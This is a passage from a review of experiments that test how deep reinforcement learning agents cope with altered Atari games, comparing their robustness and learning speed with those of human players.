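The Schema Network has a large advantage because it receives objects that have already been identified. Kansky and colleagues tried to reduce this advantage by giving A3C 34 extra image layers marking the pixels of bricks, balls and walls and the position of each part of the paddle. A3C's average with the moved paddle rose to 11.10, but the standard deviations were 17 and 20, so the gain may be due to chance. The labels made almost no difference with the wall or the random target. A lack of object labels therefore doesn't seem to be A3C's only problem.

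But the Schema Network has other advantages. Its rules are templates that apply anywhere on the screen. A rule about a ball and a paddle works just as well a few pixels higher, so moving the paddle hardly changes the task for the Schema Network. It also plans during the test, which A3C does not. The experiment compares two complete systems, so it cannot separate the effects of objects, rules and planning.

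The comparison favoured A3C in one respect, because its scores average the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Network's average all five. More seriously, Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard layout, so nobody can work out how much its score fell. A3C also trained for only 200,000 frames, which is very little for this method, although the game was simpler than Atari's. No people were tested for comparison. A person would hardly notice the moved paddle, but might well miss a ball when juggling three.

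In a better-designed test, Kansky and colleagues trained A3C and the Schema Network on a version where six colours of brick earn a point and two lose one, with the bad bricks in random places. They then tested both programs with all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. A player who has learned what the colours mean should aim for the good side. A3C showed no preference and averaged −3.80, or 1.55 with object labels, while the Schema Network averaged 5.77. Both programs had trained until their scores levelled off, so too little training is a less likely explanation here.

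This kind of experiment can also test whether an agent tunnels through the Breakout wall on purpose. In *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rebuilt three Atari games so that a researcher can pause them, edit the game state and let the agent continue. For each brick in Breakout, they removed the other bricks in its column, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel. An agent that had learned the value of a tunnel should have aimed for the remaining brick, whichever column it was in.

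Their PPO-trained agent didn't do this. It cleared one column near the centre very quickly and the next column to the left a little more slowly, but most of the other bricks took about the same time to clear. When the researchers watched it play, it kept hitting the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. They tested only one agent, and another might have learned to aim. Still, the test is better evidence than a heatmap, and it suggests that a tunnel can appear without the agent aiming for one.

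The same agent usually scored well in another test, where Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, most of which it had probably never seen. A horizontal ball never reaches the bricks or the paddle, so nobody could score with it. When the ball moved vertically, the agent sometimes kept hitting it with the exact centre of the paddle, sending it straight up and down without making progress, whereas a person would soon try something else.

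### Impossible starting positions in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid and scores the first time they cover each segment, while five enemies patrol the same lines. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues built an adjustable copy of the game and trained an improved version of DQN on it.

A game's states fall into three groups, depending on whether the agent could have met them in training. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its policy. Off-policy states are those it could reach by playing differently. Unreachable states are valid positions that no sequence of actions can produce from the normal start, such as a new game in which one segment already counts as covered. A normal Atari test uses only on-policy states, so an agent can pass it by repeating what it did in training.

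Besides the score, Witty and colleagues measured how far the network's estimate of the return, v̂(s), differed from the return the agent actually obtained:

$$\text{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

The researchers produced off-policy states by letting the agent take over games that people or other agents had begun, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions in its own game. They produced unreachable states by removing or shifting enemies, adding a segment, marking up to four segments as covered, or moving the player's starting point.

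The unreachable states hurt the agent's performance more. In one example, a single covered segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though it brought the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. With covered segments or a new starting point, the agent mostly stood still and often died without covering anything. The network also consistently overestimated its return in off-policy and unreachable states, whereas its errors in the normal game were small and went in both directions.

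Witty and colleagues trained new agents on the altered games to check whether those games were harder. With four of the five changes, the new agents reached between 74 and 94 per cent of the normal score, so greater difficulty cannot explain the collapse. With the fifth, which removed some enemies, they reached only 14 per cent, although fewer enemies should make the game easier.

Part of the problem came from how the agent had trained. Its copy of Amidar was deterministic and always started in the same position, and the enemies moved on a fixed schedule. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random actions, the agent's reward almost doubled in unreachable states and in positions from human games. A smaller network also helped somewhat, while longer training made the agent slightly worse in altered games. More varied training may therefore make an agent much less brittle,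 even with the same kind of network.

Tosch and colleagues tested whether their agent relied on the enemies moving as they had in training. They placed the enemies near the player and disabled the jump that lets the player pass over them. The agent died quickly unless the enemies moved exactly as they had in training. They concluded that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them. People would probably also find it harder to escape enemies that move unpredictably or give chase, so this test is better evidence of what the agent relied on than of brittleness.

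### The console's own game modes

Researchers who design their own changes to a game may pick ones that make agents look bad. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, avoided this by using the alternative modes that Atari's programmers built into the games decades ago for human players. They trained DQN on the normal mode of four games for 50 million frames, with sticky actions, and tested it on the other modes. They averaged each score over five training runs.

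They also tried regularisation, a standard way to stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. One technique, dropout, switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training so that it cannot depend on a few of them. The other adds a penalty for large weights to DQN's usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DQN}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The table compares these agents with DQN agents that trained on the altered mode, and with a program that repeats the best single action.

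| Altered mode | DQN from normal mode | With regularisation | DQN trained on this mode | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster and heavier traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider ship | 140.4 | 146.0 | 698.5 | 180.9 |
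| Space Invaders, invisible aliens | 179.0 | 290.0 | 518.0 | 174.6 |

The Freeway mode in which cars change speed is probably the fairest test, because it is not much harder to learn than the normal mode. DQN scored 29.9 when it trained there and 31.4 on the normal mode. But an agent trained on the normal mode scored only 15.8 when cars changed speed. In two other modes, the agent trained on the normal mode did worse than a program that always takes the same action. In heavy traffic, constantly pushing the joystick up earns 5.0 points, while DQN earned 0.2.

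DQN's result in the maze game HERO is harder to interpret. The agent scored 82 on one altered mode, compared with about 9,000 on the normal one, but the altered mode begins at level 5 and the agent only reached level 3 or 4 in normal play. A person with the same experience might struggle as well.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agents every 500,000 frames during training. In the modes with heavier traffic, the agents' scores first rose and then fell, while their scores in the normal mode kept improving. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network keeps adapting to details that matter only in its training examples.

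Regularisation helped in every Freeway mode, though Farebrother and colleagues had also used Freeway to choose the regularisation settings. In Breakout, it made the agent less brittle but lowered its score in both the normal version and the one with invisible bricks. The regularised agent's score fell 9 per cent when the bricks disappeared, from 34.1 to 31.0, while the ordinary agent's fell 40 per cent, from 72.5 to 43.4.

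The benefit was clearest when the agents trained for another 50 million frames on the altered mode. Starting from the regularised network, DQN scored 96.1 in Breakout with invisible bricks and 25.4 in Freeway with heavy traffic. Agents trained from scratch scored only 55.2 and 7.5 after 100 million frames, the same total training. The agents had therefore learned something useful for the altered modes, although this was barely visible in their scores before the extra training.

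### Lines and rectangles in the background

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) changed the background of Breakout without affecting how the game works. They trained A3C on the original game for 43 million frames, until it scored about 300 points, and then added a brick-sized rectangle, a square that moved occasionally, some green lines, or diagonal lines on the left. A3C scored 3, 0, 2 and 0 on these versions, respectively. A person could ignore all of these additions, except when a green line occasionally covers the ball.

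Further training didn't help much. Gamrian and Goldberg tried several methods, keeping some layers of the network fixed and retraining others or resetting them to random values. At best, retraining an agent took as long as training a new one from scratch. With the rectangle, new agents reliably passed 300 points, while the retrained ones struggled to reach 200 in the same time.

The good results from retraining in Farebrother and colleagues' experiments, which seem to contradict this, came mainly from regularised networks. Without regularisation, their retrained Breakout agent scored 69.1 with invisible bricks, hardly more than the 67.6 for an agent trained only on that mode. An unregularised network may adapt too closely to its first game to be a good starting point for another.

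Gamrian and Goldberg then left the agent as it was and changed the images back. They trained a second network, G, to turn each picture t of the altered game into one that looked like normal Breakout. It learned from separate collections of normal and altered images, without being told which ones matched. Other networks tried to spot the translated images among real ones, and G had to make them convincing. A reverse network also had to recover the original image from the translation, which discouraged G from losing information. The agent then used its old policy on the translated image:

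$$a \sim \pi(a \mid G(t))$$

The agent's scores rose to 362, 300, 300 and 338. The translation network needed only 100,000 frames of the altered game, and it worked well enough despite sometimes leaving out the ball or blurring the bricks. Each score comes from a single test game, and Gamrian and Goldberg chose the version of the network that gave the agent its best score, but neither fact could explain a rise from almost nothing to 300.

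The policy for moving the paddle was therefore still usable in every altered game, and the agent failed because it misread the image. A likely reason is that the background never changed during training, so nothing taught the network to ignore a line there. This means an agent can score zero even when it still has a skill the game requires.

The method worked less well on Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game. An agent that scored more than 10,000 points on the first level scored 0 on the next three. With translated images, it scored 5,350 on the second and third levels and 2,050 on the fourth. The translation network painted the colourful bonus cars red, like the ordinary cars on the first level, and the agent steered around them instead of collecting them. The later levels are also harder, with narrower roads and sharper bends, which explains some of the drop in score.

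### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, a ball travels between two paddles, and the first player to 21 points wins. The score is the difference in points, from −21 to 21. Atari's computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can therefore do well by taking a shortcut: keeping its own paddle level with the opponent's, without using the ball's position much. The opponent's paddle is also much bigger than the ball on the screen, which may make it easier for the network to use.

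In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents receive a list of objects and calculate relations between them, such as the distance between the ball and a paddle. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. From the tree, they could see when a Pong agent was using the opponent's position. When they removed the relation between the two paddles, the agent had to use the ball instead.

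They also tested ordinary deep agents by hiding the opponent from the screen while it continued to play. The agents failed to catch the ball. This result alone is weak evidence that the agents used the shortcut, because Gamrian and Goldberg's agent failed after much smaller changes to the image, and a missing paddle might confuse even a network that had been following the ball.

Freezing the opponent is a better test. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) did this by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game was running. The opponent returns the ball as usual, then stands still until the agent hits it back. The ball moves normally and all the objects look the same, so the only change is that the opponent's paddle no longer moves with the ball as it approaches the agent.

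| Player | Normal Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on normal Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO, trained with the freezing opponent | – | 18.1 |
| Human testers | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | – | −20.1 |

The trained agent went from winning easily to losing clearly. The new version is no harder to learn, since an agent trained on it scored 18.1. The human testers' scores hardly changed. Unlike most of the others, this experiment therefore has all the comparisons needed to show brittleness.

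But with a score of −12.6, the agent still won about eight points a game, far more than random play would, so it probably made some use of the ball. It also did about as well as the human testers, who lost heavily in both versions. The agent had never seen a still paddle with a ball coming the other way in training, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the loss. The decision trees are important here because they show directly that an agent can learn to use the opponent's paddle.

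Heatmaps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly, so they would not have revealed the problem. A heatmap shows which parts of the image affect the decision, but not how they affect it.

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO on nine altered versions of eight games, and its score fell in all nine. Giving every car in Freeway the same colour lowered the score from 31.4 to 24.6. Changing the maze in Ms. Pac-Man lowered it from 2,312 to 456. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, removing all the dangers lowered it from 1,838 to 0.

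In Kangaroo, the agent had learned to earn points by punching monkeys but had never learned to climb to the joey, so it scored 0 when the altered game removed the monkeys. This failure has little to do with a misread image or a shortcut. Agents trained on the altered game also scored 0, because they never found the reward at the top. Human testers did much better without the dangers. Some games had only three testers, and a larger comparison with human players followed in 2025.

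### Tiny changes to pixels

The changes described so far are visible, and nobody calculated them to fool a particular network. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Sandy Huang and colleagues did exactly that. Their method calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output, and then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the agent's preferred action a less likely:

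$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, a)\big)$$

Here x is the image, J is a loss that grows as the action becomes less likely, and ε is small enough that a person sees no difference. Such changes can badly reduce the scores of trained Atari agents.

Witty and colleagues point out that, unlike a pixel attacker, they did not choose their changes to defeat the agent, and they altered the game itself rather than only the agent's view of it. Like pixel attacks, Gamrian and Goldberg's background lines alter only the image, but anyone can see them. Weakness to such lines could cause trouble without any attacker, while weakness to pixel attacks matters mainly if someone is trying to make the agent fail.

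Training an agent on images with tiny perturbations can teach it to withstand them, but it doesn't necessarily protect the agent against natural changes in the image, such as in brightness and contrast. Ezgi Korkmaz found that agents trained this way can be more sensitive to natural changes than ordinary agents are. The training covers only images in which every pixel stays within ε of its original value, and a visible change in brightness goes well beyond that.

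### Better results from training on another version

Most of these experiments rest on the assumption that an agent does best on the version it trained on. Farebrother and colleagues describe an agent's score on that version as a theoretical upper bound. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found that the assumption is not always true. The name comes from tennis, where a beginner may learn the basic strokes faster in a calm hall than outdoors in the wind.

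They built small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and made them less predictable by changing the probability p of moving from one state i to another state j. To each probability they added a random number δ, and then rescaled the results so that they summed to 1:

$$p'_{ij} = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{ij}}$$

Here |S| is the number of states. This noise allows events that the normal rules forbid. Bono and colleagues also made more meaningful changes, such as making ghosts teleport. In total they created 60 variations, 33 of them in Pac-Man. On each noisy game, they then compared an agent trained on that game with one trained without the noise.

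In several of these games, the agent trained on the quiet version scored higher. Bono and colleagues found that this tended to happen when both agents had explored much the same situations in training. When the noisy game led to situations that the quiet-trained agent had never met, training on the noisy game was usually better.

This result is consistent with the evidence of brittleness, because both agents did worse as the noise increased and Bono and colleagues asked only which of them did better. In their main experiments, the agents used a table with a separate value for every state and action instead of a neural network, so they had no images to interpret. Bono and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning.

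There are signs that training on an easier version of a game sometimes helps an agent play a harder one. In Freeway with heavy traffic, Farebrother and colleagues' regularised agent scored 5.8 after training on the normal mode, while agents trained in heavy traffic scored 4.8. An untrained agent rarely gets the chicken across a busy road, so it seldom receives a reward to learn from. *HackAtari* reports a similar case, in which an agent failed to learn normal Freeway in 10 million steps but succeeded when it spent the first 7 million with all the cars standing still before switching to the normal game.

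## People and agents compared on the same games

A few studies have given people and agents the same game to compare how fast they learn it or how they react when it changes.

### Learning Frostbite

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player has to build an igloo and reach it before the temperature drops to zero. The player hops between rows of ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a block to the igloo and turns the floe blue, which deactivates it. Fish are worth extra points, while water, geese, crabs and polar bears are deadly. Each useful jump earns points, but finishing a level requires planning several jumps ahead.

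*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) uses the Atari game Frostbite to show how differently people and machines learn. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, and replayed each frame about eight more times during training. The professional tester had practised for about two hours, yet DQN scored less than 10 per cent of the tester's result.

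Later versions of DQN did much better. One with smarter experience replay reached 83 per cent of the tester's score, and another that also shared its weights more efficiently reached 96 per cent. But they learned slowly. The first scored below 3.5 per cent after two hours, 19 per cent after 116 hours and 46 per cent after 231 hours. Random play gets about 1.5 per cent of the tester's score.

Two of the researchers then tried the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. They scored 3,520 and 4,060 after roughly five minutes of practice, and 7,810 and 6,710 within 20 minutes, compared with the tester's average of 4,335. This was an informal experiment with two motivated people, and the videos showed them much that DQN had to discover by trial and error.

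Lake and colleagues were at least as interested in flexibility as in learning speed. They list new goals that a person who knows Frostbite could pursue at once, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every floe exactly once, dying as quickly as possible, or beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would have to train again for each new goal, because it has no input for a goal and its outputs estimate only the return from the ordinary score. Lake and colleagues also predicted that changing the colour or appearance of objects would devastate DQN's performance. They did not test this, but later experiments on altered games have largely confirmed it.

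One reviewer of the article objected that people and DQN are not really solving the same task, since a person comes to Frostbite with years of experience with other problems and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because people never start from scratch and machines meant to learn like people shouldn't either. Comparing DQN's 924 hours of play with a person's two therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from a better way of learning and how much from what people already know.

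### Learning from two hours of play

Agents now learn far faster than DQN did. A common test, Atari 100k, gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. That is 1.85 hours of play per game, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), or about a five-hundredth of what DQN had.

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a 2023 descendant of DQN. DQN updated its network once every four decisions, while BBF makes up to eight updates per decision. BBF also uses a much larger network, periodically resets part of it to prevent overfitting, and trains it to predict its own internal representation of future states.

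Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five BBF networks and averaged their estimates. Leaving out some details, the target for each network becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} Q_k(s', a')$$

Q-learning uses the highest estimate, so if a single network overrates an action, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier situations. Five networks rarely overrate the same action by the same amount, so averaging their estimates makes these errors smaller.

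Feigenbaum and colleagues report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the human-normalised scores. BBF reached 84 per cent and the five-network version 96 per cent, while a single network about as large as the five combined reached 72 per cent. To save computing time, they gave every agent two updates per decision instead of eight, so BBF scored below its best published result, which they describe as superhuman.

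On Frostbite, BBF averaged 2,419 points, about 55 per cent of the human level, and the five-network agent averaged 1,955, about 44 per cent. DQN had reached 6 per cent with 500 times as much play. Both new agents' scores varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 1,400 points across five training runs.

Other games remain much harder to learn in two hours. The five-network agent beat the human reference in 10 of the 26 games, and in Private Eye it averaged 60 points against a human score of 69,571. Results for agents that learn a model of the game are also uneven. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 156.6 per cent of the human level but a median of 71.3, because a few very high scores pull up the mean. The best agents compared in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* exceed the human score in 11 games. Feigenbaum and colleagues also describe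 the results of EfficientZero V2, which plans with a learned model, as strong.

Agents with much more playing time have also moved closer to human records. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an agent called LBC averaged about 77 per cent on a scale where the world record is 100 and very high scores are capped.

The large gap in playing time that Lake and colleagues described has therefore nearly closed on average, partly because agents now do far more computing per frame. Lake and colleagues' argument about flexibility still holds, because all these agents are tested on the same game they trained on.

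### What people already know

People learn new games quickly partly because the games contain many things they recognise. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps by removing the familiar things.

The first experiment used a small game in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, or about 3,000 inputs. Another 40 played a version with meaningless textures in place of the pictures, and they needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A learning agent with an extra reward for exploring needed about 4 million inputs for each version.

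For the main experiment, Dubey and colleagues built a larger game with ladders, spikes and an enemy, in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door. They recruited 120 new players online for each version and did not tell them the goal. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
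| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textured background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain objects hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
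| All these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing what a key or a spike looks like helped players, but seeing that something was an object helped them more. In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did.

Changes to physics and controls had a smaller effect. Dubey and colleagues rotated the screen 90 degrees in one version, so that things fell sideways, and reversed the arrow keys in another. People took about three minutes with either change.

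Many people gave up on the version without any visual clues, and the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing. The average time of 20 minutes may be too low if the people who quit would have taken longest.

The altered games might also have been harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained their agent on smaller versions of the altered games. It learned about as fast as before when they hid the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the difference between platforms and empty space. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many inputs. They attribute the slowdown to the network's filters, which treat the same pattern in the same way wherever it appears.

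Prior knowledge doesn't explain everything, however. At the small game's input rate, 20 minutes is roughly 60,000 inputs, far fewer than the 4 million the agent used on an easier game. But these players still knew that things fall, that games have goals and what arrow keys usually do.

The experiment also shows that a change can slow people down badly while barely affecting an agent. The agent learned each version from scratch, so the result doesn't show that it could move from one version to another without further training. But how easy a person finds a game depends on what they have seen before, which matters for any test built on "easy" changes.

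Familiarity can also put people at a disadvantage. In one small game with hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Simplified Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used task simplifications to make sure that the altered games were not harder than the originals. They argue that if people do as well as before or better, a drop in the agent's score must come from what the agent has learned.

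Atari's original source code is not public, so the researchers made the changes with HackAtari, a memory-editing program that now offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. For the "lazy" opponent in Pong, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, which the program uses to detect when the ball is moving towards the agent. Whenever it is, the program overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value. This freezes the opponent, so the agent can no longer use the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle.

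Freeway offers an even more obvious simplification. In the changed version all the cars stand still, and the chicken only has to keep walking.

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that learn from the screen: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO and IMPALA. They trained PPO themselves and took the others from public collections. Each agent trained on 200 million frames per game, the same as the DQN that did poorly on Frostbite, and the tests used sticky actions. The study covered 32 variations of 17 games, and none of the agents had trained on the variations. The researchers compared agents with people on one variation of each of 15 games.

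Blüml and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and deliberately did not look for professional gamers. The participants were aged 18 to 73, with an average age of 33. Each person played only one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. They received £7, plus a bonus of up to £3 for good scores.

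The researchers measured each player's change in performance relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

M is the player's score and R is the score of random play, each measured on the new and old versions of the game. A result of 0 means no change, and −100 per cent means the player does no better than random play on the new version.

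### Scores before and after the change

People's performance rose in 13 of the 15 games, sharply in 11 of them, while the agents' performance mostly collapsed. The table gives scores on the original version, then on the changed one.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
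| Frostbite, floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing, red player | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
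| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

In Frostbite, DQN scored 5,431 on the original game, far more than it did in 2015 and more than the professional tester. When the floes stopped moving, which makes every jump easier, it scored 198. The same change raised people's scores more than fivefold from 1,373. That original score is well below what the two researchers in Lake and colleagues' paper achieved, so not everyone becomes an expert after a few minutes of practice.

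Whether an agent fails can depend on a small detail. Turning all the bricks in Breakout red did not hurt PPO, whose score went from 391 to 413, but turning the paddle and ball red reduced its score to 4. PPO's network receives grey images, in which a new colour appears only as a change in brightness, so the recoloured ball may have become hard to recognise.

IMPALA was the most robust of the six agents. It lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, but its average over all the variations stayed above the human level because it often started far above it. In Breakout, for example, it lost three quarters of its points and still had more than twice the professional tester's score. In Pong it lost only three points to the lazy opponent, so at least one deep agent did not depend much on the opponent's movements.

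Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of learning from many machines may help. Its network is another possible cause, but the paper is inconsistent about which agents used which network. The main text says that only IMPALA has a more complex network than the one DeepMind used for DQN, while an appendix says PPO has an IMPALA-style network too. If the appendix is right, the type of network is unlikely to explain IMPALA's advantage over PPO.

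### Agents that receive objects

Agents that receive objects instead of the full image should at least cope with new colours. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO. Some receive an image with everything except the objects masked out. Others, including the SCoBots agents with their readable decision trees, receive a list of objects and their properties.

Colour changes hardly affected the agents that see masked images. In Boxing with a red player, one of them scored 96, the same as before, while ordinary PPO fell from 99 to −1. Two of them still beat the lazy Pong opponent by 12 points. The SCoBots agents' scores fell by about 20 per cent overall, the smallest drop of any type, and by less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games.

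But this robustness was partly due to low starting scores. The two types of agent that work from object lists scored only 38 and 21 points in normal Breakout, compared with PPO's 391, and kept those scores when the paddle and ball turned red. Changes to how a game works still caused large drops. Every object-based agent scored zero in a version of Kangaroo without dangers.

The way an agent receives the positions of objects may matter as much as receiving objects at all. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents with identical networks on 13 Atari games. One received each object's position on the screen. The other received positions and velocities relative to the player's own character:

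$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{player}}, \qquad \Delta v_i = v_i - v_{\text{player}}$$

If a cauldron is five pixels to the character's right, the second agent gets the same numbers wherever the character is on the screen, while the first agent has to learn the right response separately for each position.

On variations from HackAtari, the agent that used screen positions lost 30 per cent of its performance, while the agent that used relative positions lost only 4 per cent. The agent with relative positions also played the original games better, at 110 per cent of the human level compared with 54 per cent, so its smaller loss was not due to a low starting score. Because the agents' networks were the same, this comparison isolates the effect of relative positions much better than comparisons between entirely different systems.

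To get this advantage, Derstroff and colleagues had to read the objects from the console's memory and decide in advance which object the positions should refer to. This gave the agent knowledge about space that people bring to any game. Dubey and colleagues' results suggest that agents would benefit from this kind of knowledge.

### Weaknesses in the human comparison

Blüml and colleagues kept 128 of the 160 people who took part, leaving out those who had not finished, had stopped playing or had reported technical problems, though elsewhere the paper gives the number as 134. Either count leaves only about nine people per game, so one very good player can change the average. In Frostbite, people probably did improve on the changed version, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their scores runs from 167 to 2,834 on the original and from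 1,369 to 15,306 on the changed version.

The changed version also always came last. By then each person had played for about half an hour, and they could keep learning during the final 15 minutes, while the agents' networks no longer changed. Some of the improvement may come from practice. Having a second group play the original version twice would have shown how much. People also received a written description of the game, and the example page for Freeway includes the fact that all the cars have stopped.

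People had hardly learned to play some of the games. In Boxing, they scored −2.8 on the original version and −0.9 on the changed one, while random play scored about 1.5 and 1.1. By the formula, this is an improvement of 53 per cent, although people did worse than random play both times. Most of the agents scored 92 points or more on the original version, which left almost no room to improve, and on the changed version they fell to roughly the same level as people.

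The results for Ms. Pac-Man were similar. People's scores fell by about 37 per cent when the maze changed, and Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned safe routes that no longer existed. Most of the agents lost around 90 per cent or more, and with it nearly all of their advantage over beginners, but in this game they did not do much worse than beginners. In the new maze, DQN and IMPALA scored just over 600 points each, about the same as the people, and MDQN scored 1,412.

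The evidence is stronger where people overtook the agents. In the changed versions of Frostbite, Kangaroo and River Raid, people scored thousands of points, while none of the six agents reached 2,000. In Freeway, people beat every agent, though they beat IMPALA only narrowly.

A few reference numbers in the paper's table look wrong. It gives the professional tester 7,127.7 points in Amidar and 1,719.5 in Asterix, but in the standard list, reprinted in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, these are the scores for Alien and Amidar. The table also gives random play 63 points in Bowling, compared with the usual 23. Errors here would not affect the raw scores of agents and people, but they would make any averages that use these reference numbers slightly inaccurate.

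### The choice of changes

Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations for the human study because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to do well. The results therefore show that many games have simplifications that make agents fail, but not how often an arbitrary simplification would do so. People did worse on two of the 15, the new Ms. Pac-Man maze and a version of Bank Heist in which two police cars constantly chase the player, so these two are not simplifications by the researchers' own definition.

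Some simplifications in the wider set raised agents' scores. In the shooting game Star Gunner, stopping the flying enemies raised DQN's score from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, though PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. Freeway has a second version with stopped cars, labelled "edge", where the agents' results are almost the reverse of those in the human study. PPO scored 39, above its normal 31, and MDQN scored 40, while IMPALA dropped from 33 to 11. A researcher who tested only one of these versions could conclude that IMPALA understands an empty road and PPO doesn't, or the opposite, depending on the version.

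HackAtari can only change what the game keeps in memory, so many of its variations remove or freeze something. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt Atari games from scratch to get around this limit. In their versions, researchers can also move the ladders in Kangaroo, for instance, or turn a bonus into a penalty. PPO agents again did worse on most changes across 15 games, and improvements were rare. The finding therefore doesn't depend on the changes that HackAtari makes easy.

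Whether one version of a game is simpler than another also depends on who is playing. People have seen parked cars all their lives and know they are safe to pass. An agent trained only on normal Freeway has never seen a stopped car. If it has learned to wait whenever a car is in a certain position, it may wait forever if one stops there. This failure shows that the agent did not learn a rule such as "a car is dangerous only if it is going to hit me", but that rule was no more useful in training than a narrower one that works for moving cars.

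Some simplifications remove the agent's source of points. Without enemies in the submarine game Seaquest, points come only from rescuing divers. People scored about 12,200, but PPO and IMPALA scored zero because they had never learned to complete a rescue. Like the agents that punch monkeys in Kangaroo instead of reaching the joey, they had scored highly in the original game without the skill that the changed game tests. Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence of shortcuts, but in these cases the agents' behaviour did earn points in the original game.

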